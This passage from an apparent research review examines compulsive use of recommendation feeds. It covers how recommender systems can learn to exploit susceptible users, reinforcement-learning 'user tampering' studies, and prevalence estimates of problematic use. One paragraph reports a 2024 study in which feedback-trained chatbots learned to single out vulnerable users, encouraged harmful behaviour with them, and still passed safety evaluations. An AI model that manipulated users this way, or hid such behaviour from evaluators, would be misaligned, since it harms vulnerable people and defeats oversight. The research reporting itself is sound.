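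Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will identify both components. They also tested the method on synthetic data, where ranking by estimated benefit left users much better off than ranking by engagement. However, the simulated users followed the model's assumptions, so the test shows that the calculation works but doesn't establish whether real people return later because they benefited.

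The method handles compulsive use poorly because it counts any slow-fading effect as a benefit, including a compulsive habit that lasts for weeks. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which visits may have little to do with what the person experienced last time. The method could also miss a real benefit, since someone who finds the right recipe may be satisfied and not return for a month. The same objections apply to any company that counts more frequent visits as evidence of a better product.

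### Looking for addiction inside a session

In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) look for compulsion in viewing logs from two public datasets. One covers about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform, and the other covers 1,411 Kuaishou users who together saw almost all of 3,327 videos. They counted a new session whenever a user had paused for more than an hour.

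Their starting point is an economic theory in which past consumption of an addictive good makes consuming more of it now more rewarding. They fitted the equation

Preference score = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T is a weighted total of C for earlier videos in the session. The coefficient b captures satiation, and w captures the reinforcing effect of earlier viewing. Xu and colleagues interpret a positive w as addiction and use the ratio a/b to measure how long it lasts before fatigue sets in.

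The average w was positive in both datasets, and the estimated peak came after 6.7 minutes in the first and 4.9 minutes in the second. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern. The pattern also varied with how much people had watched. Those who had watched fewer than 100 videos had a w close to zero, and a middle group had the highest w. The heaviest users had a moderate w but a longer a/b, so the people who watched the most did not show the strongest reinforcement.

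These results are better evidence of momentum within a session than of compulsion. The preference score is the predicted probability of a click plus the share of the video the person watched. A contented viewer who settles in and watches each clip to the end would have a positive w, and so might anyone whose feed improved during the session. Watch time also contributes to both the preference score and C, so some of the relationship between them is built in.

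The measure also has a short memory. At the setting used in the main analysis, a video's weight in T falls tenfold with each step in the sequence, so one or two videos make up nearly all of the total. T also restarts with every session, so it can't detect a habit that carries over from one day to the next. Xu and colleagues support their estimates with a finding that students watched videos for 5.63 minutes on average, but that finding comes from a study of video lectures. They also report that younger people are more prone to addiction, based on shares of 35.9%, 34.1% and 30.0% for three age groups. These shares add up to 100%, so they appear to show how the users classed as addicted divide by age, not the rate of addiction in each age group.

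Xu and colleagues then used the fitted equation to train AddictSim, a language model that simulates users by predicting how long they will watch each video. Training began with a reward based on the average user and then switched to rewards fitted to individuals. On the first dataset, AddictSim's average error in predicting a session was 11% lower than with the best alternative training method. This result is useful evidence that people's viewing patterns differ, but accurate predictions of watch time would not distinguish viewer A from viewer B.

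Xu and colleagues used AddictSim mainly to test more varied feeds. They reordered the videos in sessions from the log with two algorithms that balance exposure across categories, then used the simulator to predict new watch times. The estimated peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They conclude that variety can effectively disrupt addictive patterns.

A negative w means only that earlier viewing now predicts less interest in the next video. The simulated users may have regained control, or they may simply have liked the new order less. The simulation also used only videos that the real users had already watched, so it doesn't cover what a more varied feed would have selected from the full catalogue. A randomised trial could settle the question if it asked people how they felt about their time as well as measuring how long they watched. Xu and colleagues point out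 that a company could use the same findings for growth, by scheduling content to keep adults coming back without burning them out.

### Surveys and breaks

Evidence from outside the normal log can distinguish the two viewers more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session how much they got out of it and checking how their answers change with session length. In the numerical example, a ten-clip session gives viewer A an average benefit of 23.7 and viewer B only 0.3. Viewer B benefits most from sessions of three or four clips and, on average, loses from sessions of eleven or more.

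The company would have to analyse the answers separately for different kinds of user. If it pooled equal numbers of A and B, average benefit would rise with every extra clip, from 5 in three-clip sessions to 12 in ten-clip sessions. The company would conclude that longer sessions are better, although they are worse for viewer B beyond the first few clips. The wording of the question matters too, because a survey about interests, like Meta's for Reels, would not separate A from B.

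A break in the feed is another way to tell compulsion from enjoyment, because it gives system 2 a chance to take over. In the example, if a break came before a randomly chosen clip, viewer B would leave two times in three and viewer A one time in six. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that frequent departures at breaks would therefore be evidence of moreish content. In practice, some people who were enjoying themselves might also leave because the break annoyed them.

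### An experiment with bonuses and limits

The best evidence on real users comes from an experiment that let people restrict their own future behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define self-control problems as consuming more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. Their final analysis includes 1,933 American adults recruited in spring 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app on their Android phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average at the start was 153 minutes a day.

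Allcott and colleagues assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. The first was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use over three weeks, and it reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. A temporary change in use therefore altered later use, which is how Allcott and colleagues define habit formation. A return-based method could wrongly count a slow effect like this, which can last for weeks, as benefit.

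The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 89% chose ones tight enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits at the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks. A person with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay for a restriction, so this willingness is evidence of a self-control problem that viewing time alone does not provide. Both treatments improved an overall survey measure that included addiction symptoms and wellbeing, and the gains were two to three times larger for people who had reported more symptoms at the start.

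The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps. No group in the experiment reduced its use by that amount because of limits, so the figure depends on a calculation:

1. The bonus shows how use responds to price. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar.
2. In the first three weeks, limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The pull of temptation was therefore worth about $1.09 an hour, assuming that limits removed all of it.
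3. The way the bonus effect faded shows the strength of habit. In the long run, each minute of reduced use weakens the habit enough to remove a further 0.49 minutes.

If D is the total long-run reduction, then

D = 24.3 + 0.49 × D

which gives a D of about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of 153. Habit roughly doubles the direct effect of temptation.

The third step is the least secure. It implies that the effect of limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 31% estimate may also be too low. Participants could often override their limits after a short delay, so some temptation probably remained, and most of the paper's alternative estimates are higher. Limits reduced use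 by 16% in the experiment, and 31% is a plausible long-run estimate for these participants if the model of habit is right.

People also vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (26% in the original paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13%. This spread comes from the limits participants chose, so it reflects differences in how much they wanted to cut back. The 31% is a share of time, not the proportion of users who are addicted.

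The study also doesn't measure what recommender systems contribute. The phone app recorded which app was open but not what was on the screen, and the total includes web browsers. The participants were adults who volunteered in the first months of the pandemic, before short-video feeds were as widespread as they are now. The researchers also guided people through setting limits, and they expect simply offering the tool would have had less effect.

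The brief offers a way to judge individual features. It defines a feature as addictive if people use it in the moment but would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more time. A company could run an A/B test in which everyone is offered time limits, and check whether people with the new feature set tighter ones. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that if more people voluntarily add breaks as a company optimises for engagement, the extra engagement is probably unwanted.

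This kind of test only works if people recognise their own problem. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 4% on average, even after being reminded of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues calculate that participants underestimated the strength of temptation by about 25%. Someone who doesn't expect to overuse an app has no reason to set a limit, so they would look just like viewer A.

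## Can a system exploit susceptible users without knowing who they are?

Someone who doesn't recognise their own overuse can't report it, so a recommender system usually has no record of who is susceptible. It can still exploit susceptible people if they behave a little differently from other users and it learns which clips keep users with that behaviour watching.

### From a trait to a ranking

The learning happens in small steps. After each clip, a matrix factorisation model can compare how much of the clip the user watched with how much it had predicted, then adjust two embeddings to reduce the error:

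Change in pᵤ = η × (error × qᵢ − λ × pᵤ)

Change in qᵢ = η × (error × pᵤ − λ × qᵢ)

As before, pᵤ is the user's embedding, qᵢ is the clip's, and λ weights the penalty that pulls their values towards zero. The new term η is a small step size. Suppose the model predicted that a user would watch 40% of a cliffhanger clip and the user watched all of it, so the error is 0.6. If the clip's embedding is (0, 1) and η is 0.1, the second number in the user's embedding rises by 0.06, ignoring the penalty.

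Suppose that impulsive people tend to finish cliffhangers. Each time they do, their embeddings move in the same direction, and many end up close together. The second formula also moves the clips' embeddings towards theirs. The model now places these users near the clips that hold their attention, although it has never received a measure of impulsiveness.

The group doesn't have to consist mostly of susceptible people. Suppose a cliffhanger holds susceptible users for 60 seconds and everyone else for 10, while a cooking clip holds everyone for 20. If susceptible users make up a share s of the people with similar embeddings, the cliffhanger's average is

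10 + 50 × s seconds

The cliffhanger gets more watch time on average than the cooking clip once s exceeds 20%. It averages 12.5 seconds across the whole population, where s might be 5%, but 25 seconds in a group where s is 30%. A system that maximises watch time would therefore show cliffhangers to that group and cooking clips to most other people. Seven in ten members of the group would be shown cliffhangers even though they aren't susceptible, while susceptible people elsewhere would not be shown them. The same process could concentrate dieting clips in the feeds of people with eating disorders. Researchers can check whether this happens by examining those feeds.

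In deliberate targeting, someone decides to reach impulsive users, finds a way to identify them and chooses content for them. The company in the example decided only to maximise watch time. An investigator who searched its databases for a diagnosis or the label "impulsive" would find nothing, and a ban on storing such data wouldn't stop the process. Once the company discovers where its extra minutes come from, it has a weaker defence in saying that it only meant to maximise watch time, because keeping that objective is then a choice. A company could also use the embeddings to find people at risk and protect them.

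### How much an embedding reveals

Embeddings pick up traits that nobody entered, a problem that *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) attributes to how powerfully recommender systems model behaviour. In an earlier example, described in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel compressed data on 55,000 Facebook likes into 100 components and used those to predict users' characteristics.

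*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much three recommendation models reveal about users' gender when trained on MovieLens film ratings without gender data. A separate classifier learned from the embeddings and known genders of some users, then predicted the gender of others. With a million ratings from about 6,000 people, its balanced accuracy, which gives men and women equal weight, was between 71% and 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100,000 ratings from about 1,000 people, it was between 63% and 66%.

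Other traits are much harder to recover from the embeddings. Yu and colleagues also tried to predict a feature of Kuaishou users that is encrypted in the dataset, so its meaning isn't public. Accuracy was only 13% to 15%, and trying to erase the feature from the embeddings barely changed that figure.

Erasing gender worked much better. Yu and colleagues adjusted the embeddings to minimise their mutual information with gender, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. On the larger film dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 47% and 53%, roughly chance, while a standard measure of ranking quality fell by at most about 3%. The models had therefore encoded gender even though it contributed little to ranking quality. But the method requires the true value of the trait for a sample of users, so a company would have to find out which users in a sample are susceptible to compulsive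 use before it could remove that information from its system.

Compulsive use seems to leave a detectable but weak trace in usage data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) analysed TikTok records from 107 people who had also answered questions adapted from a Bergen scale. People were classed as highly likely to be addicted if they scored at least 3 on four or more of the six items, or said they considered themselves addicted. These people watched for longer and came back more often during the day. A neural network identified them from their usage with an F1 score of at least 0.55. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so 55% on both would give a score of 0.55.

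That would be poor for a diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues conclude that predicting addiction from usage alone is rather difficult. A ranking system can work with less, as the cliffhanger example shows. It also has detailed data on which content held each person's attention. In data from a service that mixes text and video, Xu and colleagues found that interest built for about 30 seconds with text and for two to three minutes with video. However, the TikTok study can't show whether people's traits led to their heavy use or the feed helped create the compulsion that the questionnaire detected.

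### Simulated users with habits and plans

Researchers around Dimitri Ognibene at the University of Milan-Bicocca have simulated what happens when a recommender that learns only from users' responses meets users who differ in susceptibility. Each simulated user has a habitual part and a goal-directed part. The habitual part values an action by how rewarding it has been in the past. The goal-directed part builds a map of which situations follow from which actions and uses it to plan. Every decision combines their two estimates:

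Q = β × (goal-directed value) + (1 − β) × (habitual value)

Q is the user's overall estimate of how much reward an action will bring, and the mixing parameter β is the weight on planning. Suppose scrolling has a habitual value of 8 and a goal-directed value of 2, while going for a walk has values of 3 and 6. With β = 0.2, scrolling scores 6.8 and walking 3.6, so the user scrolls. With β = 0.8, scrolling scores 3.2 and walking 5.4, so the user walks. The choice switches at a β of about 0.56. Two users with the same experiences and plans can therefore act differently because they give planning different weights.

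Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings and found that more users discovered the best long-term strategy when β was higher. With β at 0.5, users also discovered it sooner if the goal-directed part updated its plans 50 times per step instead of once. They counted every user who wasn't following the best strategy as addicted, which is too broad because it includes people who are still learning.

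In another version, Bolis and colleagues set the probability of reaching the "healthy" state to zero, to represent users who can't see the benefits of healthier activities. Many more users became addicted, and the researchers concluded that imperfect knowledge makes people more dependent on social media. However, the increase also appeared at β = 0, where planning has no influence on behaviour. Imperfect knowledge can't explain that case, so the change probably made healthy activities harder to reach as well as harder to see.

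The group's main experiment is in Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. The user moves between states that represent good health, neutral activity, short and long sessions on social media, the aftereffects of overuse, and a balance between social media and other things. In each state, the user can pursue wellbeing, wait, or seek a quick reward. A short session can become a long one, with a probability of 50% in one example, and long sessions can lead to harmful aftereffects.

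The recommender is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and learns which pays best. It chooses among four kinds of content and keeps a running estimate of how well each one works:

New estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The reward is +1 if the user accepts a recommendation and −1 if they reject it. With α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, ten acceptances in a row would raise the estimate to 0.65. The recommender doesn't receive the user's β or any label for susceptibility.

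Livella and colleagues varied β and created three populations by changing how rewarding the content was:

| Population | Content |
|---|---|
| ADD | Mostly highly addictive for these users |
| NOSM | Mostly non-addictive for these users |
| NTRL | A mixture of addictive and non-addictive |

They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each configuration and classified behaviour in each 200-step stretch. They defined addiction more narrowly than the earlier paper, as choosing short-term rewards too often. "Healthy" users followed the best long-term strategy, "balanced" users alternated between social media and healthy activities, and "uncertain" users had no dominant pattern.

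Under a recommender designed only to maximise engagement, most users in the ADD population became addicted. Those in the NOSM population gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Balanced use was rare. The same learning rule therefore led to opposite outcomes, even though the recommender had no information about which population a user belonged to.

Livella and colleagues built part of this result into the design by specifying that most content would be addictive for one population. The simulations are more informative about the data required, since the recommender produced the result using only acceptances and rejections. They don't test the role of shared embeddings, because each simulation pairs one user with a recommender that learns only from that user.

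On a real service with a shared model, the problem could get worse if less susceptible users left. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a similar effect in news, where an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. This can register as better performance in the recommender's metrics. If 5% of a service's users were susceptible and half of the others left, the susceptible share would rise to 9.5%, and the model would train more on susceptible users' behaviour.

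### A second module that discourages long sessions

Livella and colleagues then tested whether a different objective would help the same users. They divided the recommender into two modules, neither of which requires identifying susceptible users. PutIn receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. PutOut receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use becomes prolonged.

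In the first version, addiction fell and balanced use became more common, but many users eventually left the platform. The results were more stable when PutIn learned slowly, because this gave PutOut time to adapt and discourage long sessions. The second version, the paired-trained recommender, used feedback from each interaction to update both modules. It reduced addiction substantially across the populations and made balanced use more stable. The design remained effective with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

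Livella and colleagues say this recommender reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement, but their paper gives no percentages for either, so it is hard to judge what a company would give up. They acknowledge that they used synthetic data and simplified users, and left out social interaction and what the content was about. They also acknowledge that addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

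PutOut also cannot distinguish a compulsive session from an enjoyable one, so in a real feed it would discourage both. Discouraging enjoyable sessions might be acceptable if the effect were mild, but the simulation doesn't measure that effect.

### When a system can gain by changing the user

The cliffhanger example needs only one-step prediction, which ranks clips by the user's immediate reaction. Any effect on the user's later preferences is a side effect. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system learns a strategy that maximises rewards over time:

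Total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here r₀ is the engagement from the current recommendation, r₁ is the engagement from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later engagement counts. If a recommendation makes a user easier to engage afterwards, the later terms grow, which raises the strategy's total.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small political feed to show how this could work. One simulated user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing or centrist one. Seeing right-wing articles makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a maximum of 75%. A one-step system would recommend left-wing articles throughout and expect 12 clicks from 30 articles. Suppose instead that eight right-wing articles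 were enough to reach the maximum. A system that began with those eight would expect

8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

Their algorithm learned a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of each 30-article sequence, it tested how the user responded to different sources. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles to left-wing users and left-wing articles to right-wing users. In the second half, it recommended articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It gave centrists what they already liked, since it could not gain by polarising them. The same phases appeared with users who were not in its training data. It had learned to sort people by their responses, without being given their political views.

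Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" when its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. This definition separates a strategy that depends on changing people from one that changes them by accident. Their results weaken the case that tampering increases rewards, because a simple alternative received similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then kept to the most successful one. They also built the polarising effect into the simulation, and they acknowledge that little can be learned from it about how tampering would appear on a real platform.

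Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of system directly. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users choose more predictably when their preferences lie in certain parts of the circle, so a system can earn more engagement by shifting preferences there. They valued the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

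| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than one-step prediction, but the items it recommended had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The one-step system also shifted preferences, though less strongly, so avoiding reinforcement learning would not entirely prevent such shifts.

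The penalised versions maximise the sum of all three values, with equal weights. This rewards the system for choosing items that the user would also have valued without its influence. With reinforcement learning, the penalty raised the value measured by users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss, though few companies would consider it slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the ordinary one-step system.

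A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and used it to simulate users. The penalised system trained on these users scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, close to the 16.05 it scored when trained on the original simulated users. Inferring preferences makes the method more practical, but still requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices.

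The penalty suits compulsive use less well because it treats a user's initial preferences as relatively safe. Someone who already scrolls compulsively would start with preferences that reflect the compulsion, so the penalty could favour preserving the habit over helping the person move away from it. Carroll and colleagues warn against keeping preferences static, and they acknowledge that their "preferences" explain momentary behaviour and don't capture long-term preferences. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, real users who temporarily cut their use also used the apps less afterwards. If extra use has the opposite effect, a system that maximises future engagement could gain by strengthening the habit.

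Experiments with language models show more directly that a system can single out a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged such behaviour with them, while treating the others appropriately. With so few susceptible users, its scores on standard tests for toxicity and for telling people what they want to hear were the same as before the training. But the feedback came from a language model, and the background information gave much clearer clues to users' character than a feed would get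 from their swipes.

### Reinforcement learning in a live feed

All of these demonstrations of exploitation come from simulations. The evidence from real people covers only separate parts of the process. Some traits can be inferred from ratings, and compulsive use is weakly detectable in TikTok records. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

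Companies use reinforcement learning in live feeds. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that Kuaishou tested such a system on 20% of users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. The system was designed to increase the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video creator. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and the share of users returning each week by 0.021%.

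These gains could come from a feed that people like slightly more, a feed that strengthens habits, or both. They are also averages, so if people watched for two hours a day, 0.131% would be about nine seconds each. If the whole increase came from 5% of users, each of them would watch for about three more minutes a day. Kuaishou could distinguish these cases by giving a sample of users a questionnaire on compulsive use before the test and comparing the change in watch time between high and low scorers. To find out whether the system had also changed what people wanted, Kuaishou would need to ask them about their preferences before and after the test.

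## Who is at higher risk of compulsive use, and how many are they?

The best-known estimates of problematic use range from about 3% to 13% of the people studied. The studies used different questions, groups of people and cut-offs, so averaging their estimates would make little sense.

Facebook produced both the lowest estimate and the most widely quoted one. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), all Facebook employees, estimated in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* that 3.1% of American users had problematic use. A later internal study put the share at 12.5% of users worldwide, or more than 360 million people, according to *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*, The Week's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

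The largest source on teenagers is a school survey that researchers run every four years with the World Health Organization's European office. *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming* (Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues, 2024) uses this survey to report that 11% had problematic use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. Lawsuits in the United States have also made internal documents from Meta and TikTok public, and *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) takes counts of minors from them.

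| Source | People | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 20,505 US Facebook users, 2018 | Serious harm to sleep, relationships, work or life overall, plus little control or strong concern about missing posts | 3.1% |
| Facebook's later study, in The Week | Facebook users in several countries | A deliberately wide definition | 12.5% |
| Boniel-Nissim and colleagues | Pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in 40 countries and regions, 2022 | At least six of nine symptoms | 11% |
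| Instagram documents, in Chapman and Steinberg | US teenage users | At least one suspect pattern of use between midnight and 4 a.m. | 11.7% |
| TikTok documents, in Chapman and Steinberg | US users under 18 | More than 3.5 hours a day | 13% |

Four of these figures are between 11% and 13%, mostly by coincidence. The Instagram and TikTok figures count behaviour, and nobody asked those teenagers whether they wanted to stop.

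### Facebook's two figures

To count as a problematic user in the 2019 survey, a person had to report serious harm, such as Facebook hurting their work "greatly" or making them lose sleep "very often". They also had to report either very little or no control over their time on the site, or strong concern about missing posts.

Cheng and colleagues call 3.1% an upper bound because other definitions require harm in several areas of life. But their definition is strict in another respect, since it counts only answers at or near the end of each scale. Someone who says that Facebook hurts their work "somewhat" and that they have "a little control" doesn't qualify. The survey also reached only people who were active on the site. Those with problematic use were 2.6 times as likely as others to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks, so the survey probably missed some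 of them.

Meta objected to the Journal's use of the 12.5% figure. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Raychoudhury argued on the company's behalf that problematic use is not addiction, and that the later study found more problematic use because it covered more, including guilt about using social media. Facebook's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), the company's notes on the study, says the study widened the definition to improve the experience of a larger group, rather than to find people with an acute condition. It also says that some questions assumed a problem, and that the researchers had done little to check how people in different countries understood the questions.

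The objection is correct that 12.5% is not a count of addicts. But differences between countries can't explain the gap between that estimate and the published figure, because the later study's estimate for the United States alone was about 10%, roughly three times the published figure. (For India and the Philippines it was about 25%.) The loaded questions can't explain the gap on their own either, since the published survey also included a question about how much Facebook "hurt" people's relationships. The wider definition is probably the main reason.

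Moira Burke, who worked on the 2019 survey, gave a similar explanation under oath. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis, M.D., M.P.H* (Christakis, 2025), written for the plaintiffs suing the platforms, quotes her as saying that the larger figure came from very different questions and different people. She also confirmed that Meta had never published that figure, which weakens Raychoudhury's claim that the company did this research in public.

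Christakis concludes from Meta's slides that 3% to 12% of users had "severe" or "extreme" problematic use and another 55% had a "mild" or "moderate" form, though he couldn't tell how the company got these numbers. Cheng and colleagues say that the published 3.1% more likely reflects a risk of problematic use, although the slides' labels make it sound like a count of severe cases. The four levels together include well over half of all users, which is too broad a group to identify people who need help.

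### Counting teenagers

The school survey used the same threshold in 2018 and 2022, so a change of definition doesn't explain the rise from 7% to 11%. Teenagers may have developed more symptoms or become more willing to report them. Cheng and colleagues found that people with problematic use were 2.1 times as likely as others to have seen posts about social media or phone addiction, which could affect how people judge their own habits. The trend also varied by country. Boniel-Nissim and colleagues report no change in Finland or Norway and a fall among boys in Spain. In 2022 the share ranged from 5% in the Netherlands to 22% in Romania. Teenagers in all these countries can use much the same apps, so the apps alone are unlikely to explain the differences.

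The 11.7% for Instagram is about 1.5 million American teenagers. The late-night patterns included repeated short sessions and frequent notification checks, which could be signs of compulsion but might also come from a teenager messaging a friend at 1 a.m.

TikTok's counts are harder to accept. The documents say that 13% of American users under 18, or nearly 9 million people, spend more than 3.5 hours a day on the app. That implies about 69 million users under 18, in a country with only about 73 million people that age, including babies. Another document counts 10 million users who spend more than six hours a day on the app, and Chapman and Steinberg presume that they are American minors. That can't be right if only 9 million American minors spend more than 3.5 hours. The figure probably covers users worldwide, because TikTok also described six hours as the 99th percentile, and if 10 million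 people are 1% of users, the total is a billion. The documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, and the companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to respond.

### Age and impulsivity

Younger people are at higher risk in most of these studies. On Facebook, users under 25 were almost twice as likely as older ones to report problematic use. *Mapping Social Media Dependency* (Schokkenbroek, Rebrean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 873 adults in the European Union and found that compulsive use tended to be lower among older respondents (a correlation of −0.21). Among schoolchildren, however, the share with problematic use rises from 9% at age 11 to a peak of 12% at 13. Cheng and colleagues cite two possible reasons for young people's higher risk: the parts of the brain that support self-control are still developing, and teenagers are more open to peer pressure.

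Most cases of problematic use can fall outside a high-risk group, even when that group's risk is double everyone else's. If under-25s made up 20% of a service's users and were twice as likely as other users to have problematic use, they would account for a third of cases. Protections limited to under-25s would therefore miss the other two thirds.

Sex predicts risk less consistently. Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to report problematic use of Facebook, but in the school survey the rate was higher among girls (13%) than boys (9%).

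The best evidence on impulsivity comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows thousands of American children from the age of 9 or 10. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) analysed data on 4,754 of them. Children who scored higher on urgency, a tendency to act rashly when feeling strong emotions, had more screen time at ages 12 to 15. The researchers measured urgency when the children's screen use was still minimal, so heavy use in their teens can't have caused it.

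Impulsivity is a central feature of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so people with ADHD may plausibly be at higher risk. But this finding is about impulsivity and hours of use, not diagnosed ADHD or compulsive use. Phone use may also contribute to ADHD symptoms, since Cheng and colleagues cite research in which phone notifications caused inattention and hyperactivity. A survey taken at one point in time couldn't separate the two directions of influence.

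Christakis cites a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which fear of missing out correlated more strongly with problematic social media use (0.49) than with social media use in general (0.32). Squaring the correlations gives a shared variation of about 24% with problematic use and 10% with general use. The link with problematic use may partly reflect overlapping questionnaires, because some measures of problematic use include questions about missing out.

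### Depression, anxiety and suicidal behaviour

Researchers have also used the ABCD data to study how addictive use develops. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025), published in the medical journal JAMA, covers 4,285 children with an average age of 10 at the start. The researchers measured addictive use in the second, third and fourth years and grouped children whose scores followed similar paths. For social media, they compared two groups with a group whose scores stayed low:

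| Path of addictive social media use | Risk of suicidal behaviour relative to the low group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 2.14 times | 1.61 to 2.85 |
| High, then peaking | 2.39 times | 1.66 to 3.43 |

Nearly a third of the children had an increasing path for social media or mobile phones. The statistical model groups children by the shape of their scores, not by a clinical threshold, so this doesn't mean that a third were addicted. Differences in general symptoms were much smaller than the doubled risk might suggest. The largest gap in internalising symptoms, which include depression and anxiety, was for video games, at 2.03 points, or about a fifth of the scale's standard deviation of 10.

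Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with any of these outcomes. The comparison with addictive use is uneven because the study measured screen time at about age 10 and addictive use two to four years later, much closer in time to the outcomes. The result has still attracted attention as evidence that compulsion matters rather than hours.

Other analyses of the same children find links with hours of use. *Screen time and mental health* reports that screen time was associated with later symptoms of depression and conduct problems. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* links social media use to depression, especially among heavy users, but not to anxiety. Among adults, *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022) found a small negative correlation between time on Facebook and wellbeing. Hours of use therefore seem to be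 a weak indicator of distress.

### Loneliness and upheaval

People's risk depends on their circumstances as well as their traits. In the Facebook survey, people who had been through a breakup in the previous two months were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, and those who had moved to a new city were about twice as likely. Both events can leave someone lonely, although the survey didn't measure loneliness. Schokkenbroek and colleagues used a broader measure that combines social activity, health and satisfaction with life. Its correlation with compulsive use was −0.19, which means the two share less than 4% of their variation.

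Teenagers can be in frequent contact online without being lonely. Boniel-Nissim and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the school survey in which teenagers who were in touch with others almost all day, but had few symptoms of problematic use, reported the most support from friends and classmates. Those with problematic use reported the worst mental and social wellbeing.

### Which comes first?

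Most of these associations could run in either direction. A breakup may lead someone to message friends late into the night or keep checking a former partner's profile, but heavy use may also have helped end the relationship. Cheng and colleagues raise a third possibility, that people who are unhappy after a breakup judge their existing habits more harshly. Facebook similarly notes that people may scroll because they can't sleep.

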